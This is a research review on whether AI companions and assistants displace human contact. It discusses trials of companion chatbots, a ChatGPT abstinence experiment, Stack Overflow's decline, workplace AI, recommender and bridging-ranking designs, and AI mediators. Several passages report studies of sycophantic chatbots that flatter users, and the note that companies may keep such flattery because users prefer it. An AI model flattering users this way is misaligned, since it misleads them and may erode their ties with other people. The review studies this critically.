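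It is unclear whether AI companions mostly attract isolated people. Crédoc, a French research centre that studies living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 use an AI for psychological support, as a friend or as a romantic partner. People who used AI in these ways had more active social lives than average but still felt lonely. If that is typical, many users have plenty of social contact that companions could displace. A simple comparison of users with non-users could also make companions appear to improve people's social lives, when sociable people were just more likely to try them.

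People with small social networks may still fare worse. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which people with few social contacts who sought companionship from chatbots had poor well-being. This is a correlation, and people with few contacts often have poor well-being anyway. But in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the strength of people's social networks made no detectable difference to the main effects of sycophancy. The French trial should be more informative because Fréget and colleagues planned to compare participants by initial loneliness, age, relationship status and how often they worked from home.

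Companions could also increase inequality when institutions use them to replace people. Suppose a housing association replaces the volunteers who visit elderly tenants every week with a companion app to save money. The tenants might feel no lonelier when surveyed, but each would lose a tie to someone who was probably younger, perhaps better off, and might have known how to appeal against a benefits decision. Tenants who could afford to go out or pay for help would be less affected. Studies of people who download companions for themselves would miss this effect, because these tenants would not have chosen the app over company.

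The volunteers would lose ties as well. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that friends and relatives of companion users lose company and support without having chosen to use an AI. None of the experiments described here surveyed these friends or relatives. If a French participant skipped dinner with her brother, he may also have eaten alone, but the trial would have counted only her dinner.

### Whose company people lost

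None of these studies reports the social group of the people whose company participants lost. Fang and colleagues measured socializing with family and friends, Zhang and colleagues asked for an amount of time, and the French trial counted meals and meetings. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest. In some of their studies, they recorded whether the person a participant would confide in was a friend, relative or partner and how close the two were, but not that person's language, political party, class or ethnicity.

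It isn't safe to guess from the kind of contact a person gives up whether their remaining contacts will be more or less mixed. DiPrete and colleagues found that family networks in the United States can be more mixed in some respects than those from work or clubs, even though relatives might seem to be the people most like oneself. A man who stops having Sunday dinner with his parents may lose his only meal with anyone who votes differently. If he instead gives up a drink with colleagues from his own profession, he loses company, but his remaining contacts may become slightly more mixed.

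Researchers could ask people whom they ate with and which group each person belonged to, but a small effect would be hard to detect. Suppose 100 people in a control group share 400 dinners a week with others, and 100 of those dinners are mixed, meaning they include people from different language groups. In the AI group they share 388, or 3% fewer. If the 12 missing dinners are typical, 3 of them would have been mixed, and the mixed share stays at 25%. If 6 of them would have been mixed, the share falls only to 24.2%. By the rule of thumb for comparing two shares, a study would need about 50,000 dinners in each group to detect that fall reliably, and more because the same people dine together repeatedly.

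A better approach would be to ask participants, before random assignment, to list 20 people they know, including some they see only a few times a year, and to note each person's language or party. A year later, the researchers could ask participants when they last spoke with each person on the list. This would show which ties had lapsed and whether those ties crossed language or party lines. It would also include acquaintances whom participants had lost touch with and would no longer think to mention.

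## Asking an AI instead of another person

People mostly use AI assistants for practical help, not for company. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of use, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. If assistants weaken ties, they probably do so mainly by answering practical questions, such as those about recipes, spreadsheets and customs forms, that people would otherwise ask each other. The bookkeeper wasn't lonely when she asked a chatbot about a refund, but she and her colleague had one less conversation because of it.

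### Why small requests matter

A request gives two people a reason to be in touch. After eight months of silence, it is easier to ask an old flatmate how long she cooks her lentils than to write to her with nothing to say. Her answer is also a small favour, and exchanged favours are part of Granovetter's definition of a strong tie. Once she has helped, she can more comfortably ask for something herself.

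Losing these requests does the most damage to ties that have few other occasions for contact. Suppose two people are in touch at random moments, $\lambda$ times a year on average. The chance that a whole year passes in silence is

$$e^{-\lambda}$$

The bookkeeper talks to her sister 50 times a year, ten of them to ask for advice. If she asks a chatbot instead all ten times, a year without contact is still practically impossible. She is in touch with the flatmate three times a year, twice to ask a question. If she takes those questions to a chatbot too, the chance of a year without contact rises from 5% to 37%. She is more likely to lose touch with the flatmate, even though she gives up five times as many conversations with her sister.

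It is less clear that AI takes over questions to acquaintances first, but there are two reasons it might. People often ask acquaintances about things their close friends don't know, and chatbots are good at supplying that kind of general knowledge. Asking an acquaintance can also be more awkward than asking close family, since few people worry about looking ignorant in front of a sister. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "help-seeker's dilemma", in which people who ask for help have to admit they need it and may feel indebted afterwards. It cites a study in which workers felt less indebted when they got help from AI, and then went back to it more often.

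An acquaintance may know things that no chatbot does, such as which official at the port answers the phone. When anyone could answer a question, people probably ask whoever is nearest, usually a partner, a relative or a close friend. If so, AI would mostly replace conversations that these close relationships don't depend on, and people could spend the time they save with each other.

Either way, segregation would rise only if cross-group ties depended more on people asking each other questions than within-group ties did, as in the earlier example of an assistant that answers every question. No one seems to have directly measured whether they do.

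### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues tested whether practical use of AI displaces contact with other people. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and another 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Before the experiment, 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

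The table compares how much the two groups changed from their starting points, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| In-person contact, from the main surveys | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Number of people they interacted with, from daily reports | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
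| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban ended | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The effect on loneliness was small. If the groups had started out equal, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would have been less lonely than one from the other group about 53% of the time. The evidence that people had more contact is somewhat stronger, because it appears in both the main surveys and the daily reports.

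The evidence that giving up AI increased the time people spent socializing is weaker. The average difference between the groups over the two weeks was not significant, although Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase was. The gap did widen significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the two weeks, so a longer trial might have found a clear difference.

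These results count against the idea that people were already using the time AI saved them to socialize with friends. If they had been, giving up AI should have made them work longer or socialize less, but neither effect was detectable. Two weeks may be too short to show either effect, though, because people can put off some tasks until they can use AI again.

Participants' own accounts give only limited support to the idea that questions drove the change. At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. About 20 people (7.7% of responses) said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general, 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no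 change. The 7.7% figure could be too low, because people might not connect a long chat with the small question that started it. But participants also knew what the experiment was about, and some may have looked for a change to report.

Unequal dropout is a more serious problem. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, whose bonus for giving up AI was \$5.71 instead of \$80. At the same completion rate, the one-day group would have had 37 more people. By a rough calculation, the whole effect would disappear if those people's loneliness had fallen about 0.74 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed, which is unlikely. However, an extra fall of about 0.08 standard deviations would have made the result statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues corrected for dropout statistically and got estimates of similar size,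 but such corrections can't account for reasons for dropping out that the surveys didn't record.

The participants were also volunteers. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for \$40 a week. The people who refused may depend on it more, and it is hard to say whether they would have called a friend without it or struggled on alone. The researchers also couldn't hide from participants which group they were in. Someone who has agreed to two weeks without AI may decide to see more people as part of the same effort.

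The study probably understates the effect, because 19% of those who finished in the two-week group broke the ban at least once and the main analysis still counts them as having given up AI. On the other hand, the researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The estimate was smaller than that and only just significant, and such estimates often shrink when someone repeats the study.

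The later survey is harder to interpret than the table suggests. Two weeks after the ban, the two-week group still reported using AI less than the one-day group, so their lower loneliness could have come from lighter AI use or from contacts they had revived. However, the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use. More people had also dropped out by then, with 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group responding.

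Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. This fits the idea that people gradually lose the habit of asking each other. It could also mean that early adopters differ from other users.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that practical use of AI displaces contact. This is consistent with the French companion trial, in which adding AI conversations made people lonelier. But Zhao and colleagues counted the people participants met rather than their social ties, and did not record which groups those people belonged to, so the extra contact could have been with a neighbour from another country or with the same friends as usual.

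### Questions that people used to ask in public

Public questions leave a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, provided an early test when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used traffic to other popular websites to estimate that by March 2023 Stack Overflow was getting about a million fewer visitors a day than it otherwise would have, a fall of roughly 12%. The number of questions also fell, especially on topics with plenty of public code for AI to learn from. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less.

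*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that the decline continued, with new questions falling 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. It argues that AI was not the only cause, and cites layoffs at the company that runs the site as a sign of earlier trouble. The layoffs are weak evidence of this because they took place in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared.

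The remaining questions are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that easy ones fell sharply while difficult ones became more common. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) report that users who had mainly asked questions began to answer more, but their answers were less likely to be accepted than before. Users who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers. Beginners and experts therefore seem to have fewer simple exchanges in which one clearly needs the other.

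Most of these exchanges were between strangers who never spoke again, so asking an AI instead seldom ends an existing tie, though it may prevent a new one from forming. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions were older on average after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that newer, "less socially embedded" users were the most likely to leave. This fits the view that AI draws away a network's least connected members first. But they measured account age, not social ties, and a drop in new sign-ups for any other reason would also have raised the average age.

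By contrast, Burtch and colleagues found no decline in the programming communities on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. They suggested that social bonds had protected these communities. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) looked beyond programming and compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, on topics such as law, money or computers, with 90 hobby communities, on topics such as knitting and houseplants.

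From December 2022 to May 2023, the number of posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The rise could have been chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts might have concealed a decline, so the researchers ran samples of posts through a detector. By their best estimates, there were too few AI-written posts to hide even an 8.3% fall, the smallest that earlier studies had reported for Reddit, though some of the margins of error were wide enough to leave that possible.

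Ibrahim and Zaki also show how easily a study can mistake an existing decline for displacement by AI. Posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT appeared. But when the researchers repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found that posts to these communities had already been falling by about 18% a year.

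They argue that drift of this kind could explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole decline of Stack Overflow. At 18% a year, a site would lose about a third of its questions in 25 months, but Stack Overflow lost three-quarters. For drift to explain that loss, Stack Overflow's earlier trend would have to have been much steeper.

The two sites may differ because a programmer with a broken script wants it fixed, while someone who asks strangers about a dispute with a landlord may also want to hear from people who have been through one. The Reddit result also covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Posts to the advice communities were 24% higher in a later comparison using 2024 and 2025, but that figure is hard to interpret because Google had by then changed how it presented Reddit's content. Post counts also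 can't show whether the same people kept talking to each other. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to follow individual accounts because some communities they studied were for people dealing with grief or abuse.

### Colleagues, email and meetings

Workplaces are a better place to look for effects on social ties because colleagues deal with each other repeatedly. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* liked working with people but said "it's sad that I 'need' them less now."

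Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Their ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when they had imagined using AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and was not statistically significant for looking up information (0.12 points).

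That counts against the customs refund example, which is a request for information. Participants said they didn't like to bother colleagues with facts they could find themselves, so there may be few such requests for AI to replace. But the imagined colleagues were peers who knew much the same things as the participants, whereas the bookkeeper asks someone in another department because that person knows something she doesn't. The study also measured only what people intended to do in a hypothetical office.

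Participants were also 0.31 points more inclined to seek help after using the AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than after using it privately. Some said this was because they would not have to describe the problem from scratch. A private chatbot may therefore discourage contact partly because nobody else knows its user has a problem.

Microsoft's records of what workers did show less change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant for six months. Those offered it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and regular users spent 3.6 fewer, out of an average of nearly 12. But they replied to about as many email conversations as before and spent as much time in meetings. Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted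 work.

The workers in this trial kept up their correspondence in less time and did not spend the time they saved in more meetings. This is reassuring about formal contact, but people are more likely to ask a colleague a quick question by chat or in person, and the main results cover neither. The researchers knew how many different people each worker emailed and met one-to-one before the trial, and used these numbers to help predict who would adopt Copilot. Comparing them with later ones would have come much closer to measuring ties.

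The trial also ran from September 2023 to October 2024, when AI was much less capable. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and emails and meetings depend on other people's habits as well as one's own. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference in teams where more people had Copilot, but even in those teams, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it.

One experiment measured workplace networks and found that they grew. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some teams received an AI assistant customized with the company's knowledge, while others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had more connections than the others and exchanged knowledge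 more often. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge, while generalists had the larger increase in projects carried out.

This is direct evidence against the view that colleagues must have less to discuss when an assistant answers their work questions. The reason for the result is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff, and proposes that AI makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator. The revised version proposes instead that AI frees up time for collaboration. Both versions also suggest that people who use an assistant become more useful for colleagues to consult.

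If that last explanation is right, the gain might disappear as more employees get the assistant, because they would have less reason to consult a colleague who has it. Having more connections also doesn't show that sales and support staff became more closely linked, because the new connections could be within their own departments.

Some AI tools seem to help more people contribute to a project without drawing them into its conversations. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined 1,356 open-source software projects. After developers began to use AI chat for coding, projects generally gained contributors and the work became less concentrated among a few people, but communication stayed concentrated. The projects were not randomly assigned to use AI, so growing projects may have been more likely to adopt it.

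*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) can support either side of the argument. In a one-day experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 employees developed ideas for real products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges rated the quality of the ideas without knowing how each had been developed.

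| Working arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share of ideas in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. AI gave people access to the other department's way of thinking, which could make it easier for the two departments to work together later.

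But they had gained it without speaking to anyone from the other department. Before the experiment, managers had complained that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet. If one person with AI does as well as a mixed pair, managers can avoid the scheduling problem by not holding the meeting. The company's ideas would become less divided, but its staff would have fewer ties across departments, a loss that judges who saw only the ideas would not notice.

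The results still gave some reason to keep the pairs, since pairs with AI produced the most top-rated ideas, although their lead over individuals with AI could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Participants felt more enthusiastic when they worked with AI, whether alone or in pairs, so a person working alone might not miss having a partner. The experiment lasted one day, with no follow-up on whether the pairs stayed in touch.

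A trial by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, has a similar design but will record how often workers consult teammates and supervisors, and at what point in their work. It is due to run until February 2027. If the researchers also record each person's department, they could see whether workers with AI stop consulting colleagues in their own department or those in other departments.

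## Designs that keep people in contact across groups

A company that found its assistant had cut contact between two departments could change how the assistant works instead of withdrawing it. Researchers have proposed such changes for people recommenders, feeds, writing assistants and chatbots. Most trials of these designs measured attitudes or the tone of a conversation, and few recorded whether anyone gained or kept a tie.

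### Suggesting people from another group

The simplest change is to have a people recommender suggest more people from other groups. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations*, worked out when this would benefit the users of a professional network. Their model has a privileged and an unprivileged group, and each person needs one opportunity, such as a job. Some people hear of several and pass the spare ones to randomly chosen contacts. Forming a link costs both people some effort, unless the platform suggested it, in which case it is free. Person $i$'s expected benefit is

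$$u_i = 1 - p_i \prod_j \left(1 - \frac{\mu_j}{d_j}\right) - \gamma m_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that $i$ hears of no job independently, $\mu_j$ is the number of spare jobs that contact $j$ can expect to pass on, and $d_j$ is the number of contacts $j$ has. The last term is the cost of a link, $\gamma$, times the number of links $i$ formed without a suggestion.

Suppose each person hears of either two jobs or none, and the chance of hearing of two is 75% in the privileged group and 10% in the unprivileged group. Forming a link takes effort worth a tenth of a job's value. A privileged person gains 0.19 of a job's value from a first link with another privileged person, which exceeds the effort, but only 0.025 from one with an unprivileged person. Two unprivileged people would gain 0.09 each, slightly less than the effort. Only privileged people form links, so a platform that suggests no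 contacts widens the gap between the groups, even though no one in the model prefers their own group.

The next table shows how many people get a job if the groups are the same size and each person's only contact is one the platform suggested.

| Suggested contacts | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
| All from the same group | 94% | 19% | 56% |
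| Same group for half the people, other group for half | 86% | 48% | 67% |
| All from the other group | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Suggesting contacts across groups wastes fewer jobs, because a privileged contact has no use for a spare job 75% of the time, compared with 10% for an unprivileged one. Dwork and colleagues prove that a larger share of cross-group suggestions raises both the average benefit and the benefit to the worst-off person, provided that the groups are unequal enough and the two shares being compared are far enough apart. Increasing the total number of suggestions does not always help, because several people may then pass jobs to the same contact.

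Privileged people lose out, because they do better with contacts from their own group. In the model they accept the suggestions anyway, since adding a link has no downside for them. Dwork and colleagues leave the possibility that people reject suggestions to future work.

In the simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues, too, everyone accepts the suggested person. Their recommender combined similarity of opinion with common friends. When it matched opinions strongly, opinions were least extreme if it gave similarity of opinion a weight of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 and responded only weakly to common friends. An exponent sets the strength of that response. With an exponent of 3, the common-friends part of the recommender favours a candidate with eight common friends over a candidate with one by about 512 to 1. With an exponent of 0.3, the ratio is less than 2 to 1, and with an exponent of zero,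 that part would choose at random. The best results came from exponents below 0.4, so the benefit may come more from nearly random suggestions than from common friends. Real users would probably ignore many of those suggestions.

In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024), Martel, Mosleh and colleagues tested how Twitter users respond when an account favouring the other party follows them. They created human-looking accounts that favoured a party and had them follow about 2,000 users in one experiment and 4,000 in another. In the first, users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. The second experiment added politically neutral accounts. By a rough calculation from its published estimates, about 17% of users followed back an account from their own party, 12% a neutral one and 5% one from the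 other party, while 9% blocked the account from the other party and most neither followed nor blocked it.

These accounts announced their party in their profiles and shared partisan news. A recommender could instead introduce a conservative to a socialist because both keep bees, and they might become friends before either learned how the other votes. Still, in a survey, Martel and colleagues found that people were about three times as likely to block a political opponent's account as a neutral one even when they saw none of its posts, so the partisan label alone has some effect.

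People may also ignore a prompt. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, bought advertisements on X to encourage followers of health misinformation to follow a reliable source instead. About 1% of 28,582 views led to a click. For the one source whose followers the researchers could track, 14,471 views produced three new followers. An advertisement for health information is a poor proxy for a suggestion to connect with someone who has mutual friends, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will accept a platform's suggestions.

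Varied suggestions can have a lasting effect when people accept them. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) randomly changed the suggestions that about 500,000 new Twitter users saw in 2016. The top 20 accounts on each user's list came from one, two or three clusters. Among users who accepted all 20, the accounts they followed were 64% more similar, measured by shared followers, with one cluster than with three, and the gap persisted. But among users who went on to follow 30 accounts, the networks hardly differed, because people had added choices of their own.

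Users who were shown varied suggestions were about as likely as other users to be visiting Twitter three months later, so the design need not drive new members away. But Su and colleagues measured the structure of people's networks, not their group membership, and someone with separate clusters of colleagues, cousins and classmates could still know only people who speak the same language.

A platform could avoid the problem of refusal by bringing people to the same places instead of proposing friendships. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) used location data from four US metropolitan areas to simulate three years of restaurant recommendations. The algorithm that best predicted past visits left people 15–21% more segregated by income than they actually were. Promoting less popular restaurants reduced segregation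 under three of the four algorithms, but it also reduced accuracy modestly. The study measured time spent in the same places as people from richer or poorer neighbourhoods, not social ties, though regulars at the same café might form them.

### Ranking by approval from both sides

A platform can also promote content that appeals to people who usually disagree, an approach researchers call bridging-based ranking. Community Notes, a feature of X, uses it for fact-checking. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and X publishes the notes that score well enough. Until the end of February 2022, a note needed positive ratings from at least 84% of its raters. Suppose 40 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning volunteers rate three notes.

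| Note | "Helpful" votes from the left | "Helpful" votes from the right | Share of all votes | Average of the two sides' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 86% | 65% |
| B | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 12 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 42% | 60% |

The old rule would publish only note A, because the larger side supports it unanimously. If the two sides count equally, note B comes first.

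X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. Its algorithm infers from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is the user's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on the main line of disagreement. If a note pleases only people on its own side, the last term accounts for much of their approval. The note's helpfulness, $i_n$, is high only if people like it more than their positions would predict. X publishes a note once this score reaches 0.40.

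*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares ratings in the months before and after the change. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors therefore disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the divide between the camps less closely. Both changes also appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, which makes it less likely that newcomers caused them. Contributors may have adapted to the new rule, since a banner had told them about it. Because X changed the rule for everyone at once, other events in 2022 could also have contributed.

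In these interactions, people rate strangers' notes without getting to know the writers. The notes also seem to have little effect on other connections. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that a published note briefly cuts a post's reposts by nearly half but barely changes the author's follower count.

The main drawback is that many notes appear late or never. According to Bertani and colleagues, only about 13% of posts that have had at least one note written for them display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. If the rate of reposting kept halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts would come before the note.

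Requiring approval from both sides can also hide a note that is correct but unwelcome. Note A might accurately correct a false claim that the right believes. Wider approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Nor did independent evaluators who judged 160 notes rate those from after the change significantly more helpful. The objection is strongest for fact-checks, where accuracy matters more than agreement. Favouring what both sides enjoy does less harm when a feed is choosing between two opinions or two jokes.

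*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested this approach on feeds for six months. One of its five algorithms, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. Diverse Approval alone had no statistically significant effect on polarization, and its users spent less time on X. Together, the five algorithms reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The clearest individual results came from adding news and from an algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones.

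The polarization index includes how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party, so it comes closer to measuring social ties than most measures of opinion do. But the researchers did not count such friendships. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the algorithm added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

A shorter experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports the shorter experiment's effect as 2.1 points on the same scale. The two results are similar enough to suggest that feeds slightly affect how people feel about opponents. The effects could be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones. In the six-month experiment, the researchers could not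 change participants' feeds on phones or the feeds of participants' friends.

X began a pilot in June 2025 to identify posts that people with different perspectives like (Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025)). The pilot collected the ratings a bridging feed would need but did not yet create such a feed. Social Media Today reported that the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post, although X might later use them to highlight posts.

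### AI mediators

An AI mediator tries to improve a conversation between people who have already met. Much of the recent work builds on two experiments. One is the rephrasing experiment described earlier. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control and offered one person in each pair the AI's suggested rephrasings. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more willing to respect opposing views.

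*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI drafted statements that a whole group might endorse. Participants first gave their opinions in writing, then criticised a draft, which the AI revised. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The successful statements took up dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position, which matters because such a system might otherwise please the majority by leaving out everyone else.

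These designs require different amounts of contact between people. In the gun-control chats, two strangers talked to each other with an AI's help. People who draft a statement through an AI can reach agreement without talking to each other at all, and in the *Habermolt* system an agent can even argue for someone who is absent. This saves time, and a town council that needs a budget may care only about the agreement. But it also removes the conversation in which two residents might have discovered that their children go to the same school.

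In the more recent chat-room experiment, relational assistance led people with different opinions to share rooms more often, but no one checked whether they wanted to meet again.

Evidence from Reddit suggests that a single exchange between supporters of opposing parties seldom leads to much further contact. *Integrated or Segregated?* (2024) examined what people did after such an exchange in a community tied to neither party. The exchanges predicted more activity in the other party's communities mainly for people who were already willing to engage with other opinions. The study found no strong sign that they drove people back to their own side. A mediator may therefore do little harm, but the people most likely to seek further contact after a good conversation may be those who least needed a mediator.

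Lasting contact also requires some way to get back in touch. The University of British Columbia students who exchanged contact details after texting each other had a named partner and a reason to write every day, but no AI to improve their messages. Researchers could test a mediator in a similar way by pairing people from different groups, randomly giving half the pairs a mediator, letting all of them exchange details at the end, and asking three months later who was still in contact. If pairs with and without a mediator kept in touch equally often, that would suggest that any improvement the mediator made to the conversation did not lead to more lasting ties.

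### Assistants that send users back to people

A chatbot could answer a question and add that a friend might know more. Even occasional referrals could help maintain a weak tie. If using an assistant cuts the Antwerp bookkeeper's questions and greetings to her old flatmate from three a year to one, on average, the chance that a year passes without contact is 37%. If the assistant referred her back to the flatmate just once a year, on average, that chance would fall to 14%.

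A general suggestion to "ask someone you trust" would probably not support ties across groups, because most people would turn to a partner or close friend. The assistant would have to suggest the flatmate, or the colleague in customs, by name. It would need to know who the user's contacts are and what they know about, and the colleague might not want a machine to volunteer her time. Inside a company, people could list the subjects they are happy to answer questions about. Among friends, the user could keep a short list of people she would like to hear from more often.

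No published trial seems to have compared an assistant that makes such referrals with one that doesn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes limits on use and referral to human support as possible measures the researchers hope to identify, not as proven ones. Agents now on sale, such as Meta's Muse, could take a more active part, for example by reminding a user planning a dinner party of a neighbour she has not invited before.

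The evidence for limiting use is somewhat better. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks, participants had more contact with people. But these were volunteers who stopped completely, so we shouldn't expect the same effect from a pop-up that users can dismiss. Limits also take away help that people need. Someone who uses a chatbot to write to a landlord in a second language could lose contact across groups. Limits therefore make more sense for long personal conversations than for translation or practical tasks, and when users set them for themselves.

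Companies could also make their chatbots flatter users less, which may help preserve people's inclination to ask each other for advice. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had used a neutral AI preferred close friends and family to the AI for personal advice by a wider margin than people who had used a sycophantic one. The difference was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the study found no change in time spent with others.

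Many users like the flattery. In the researchers' blind comparison, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Yet in a separate study by the same researchers, people said they valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. People's stated preferences thus differ from what they choose after talking to a chatbot. A company that judges its designs by which conversation users want to continue will tend to keep the flattery, and a competitor that removes it may lose customers. User choice alone is therefore unlikely to produce the design that best protects people's other relationships. A company could instead ask users in advance how they want the chatbot to behave, when they are not in the middle of a quarrel.

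### The objection that steering is manipulation

All these designs influence whom users meet, what they read or whom they ask for help, sometimes to serve a social goal that the users did not choose. A woman who joins a networking site to find a job may resent learning that the site has used her to reduce segregation. The objection is stronger when the site infers her politics or ethnicity to do this.

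One reply is that existing systems already steer people. A recommender that ranks candidates by common friends affects segregation whether or not its designers intend it to, and in the model by Dwork and colleagues, even a platform that makes no suggestions widens inequality. Leaving things as they are is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't show that a company may pursue any goal it likes without telling anyone.

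Consent is a stronger reply, and researchers have obtained it in some cases. Participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* agreed to take part and installed the extension themselves. For the Twitter experiment with new users, Su and colleagues instead cite approval from a university ethics board, which considered the risk minimal because all the suggestions came from Twitter's normal list of candidates. That may be enough for a brief experiment, but a permanent policy of mixing groups would need more justification.

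Requiring consent also limits how many people a design can connect. If a random 10% of users turn on cross-group suggestions, both people have agreed in only 1% of possible pairs. If one person's agreement is enough, 19% of pairs qualify, but some people will receive invitations because of a setting someone else turned on. This seems acceptable if they can decline as easily as with any other invitation. The people who opt in may also be the ones who already have friends in other groups.

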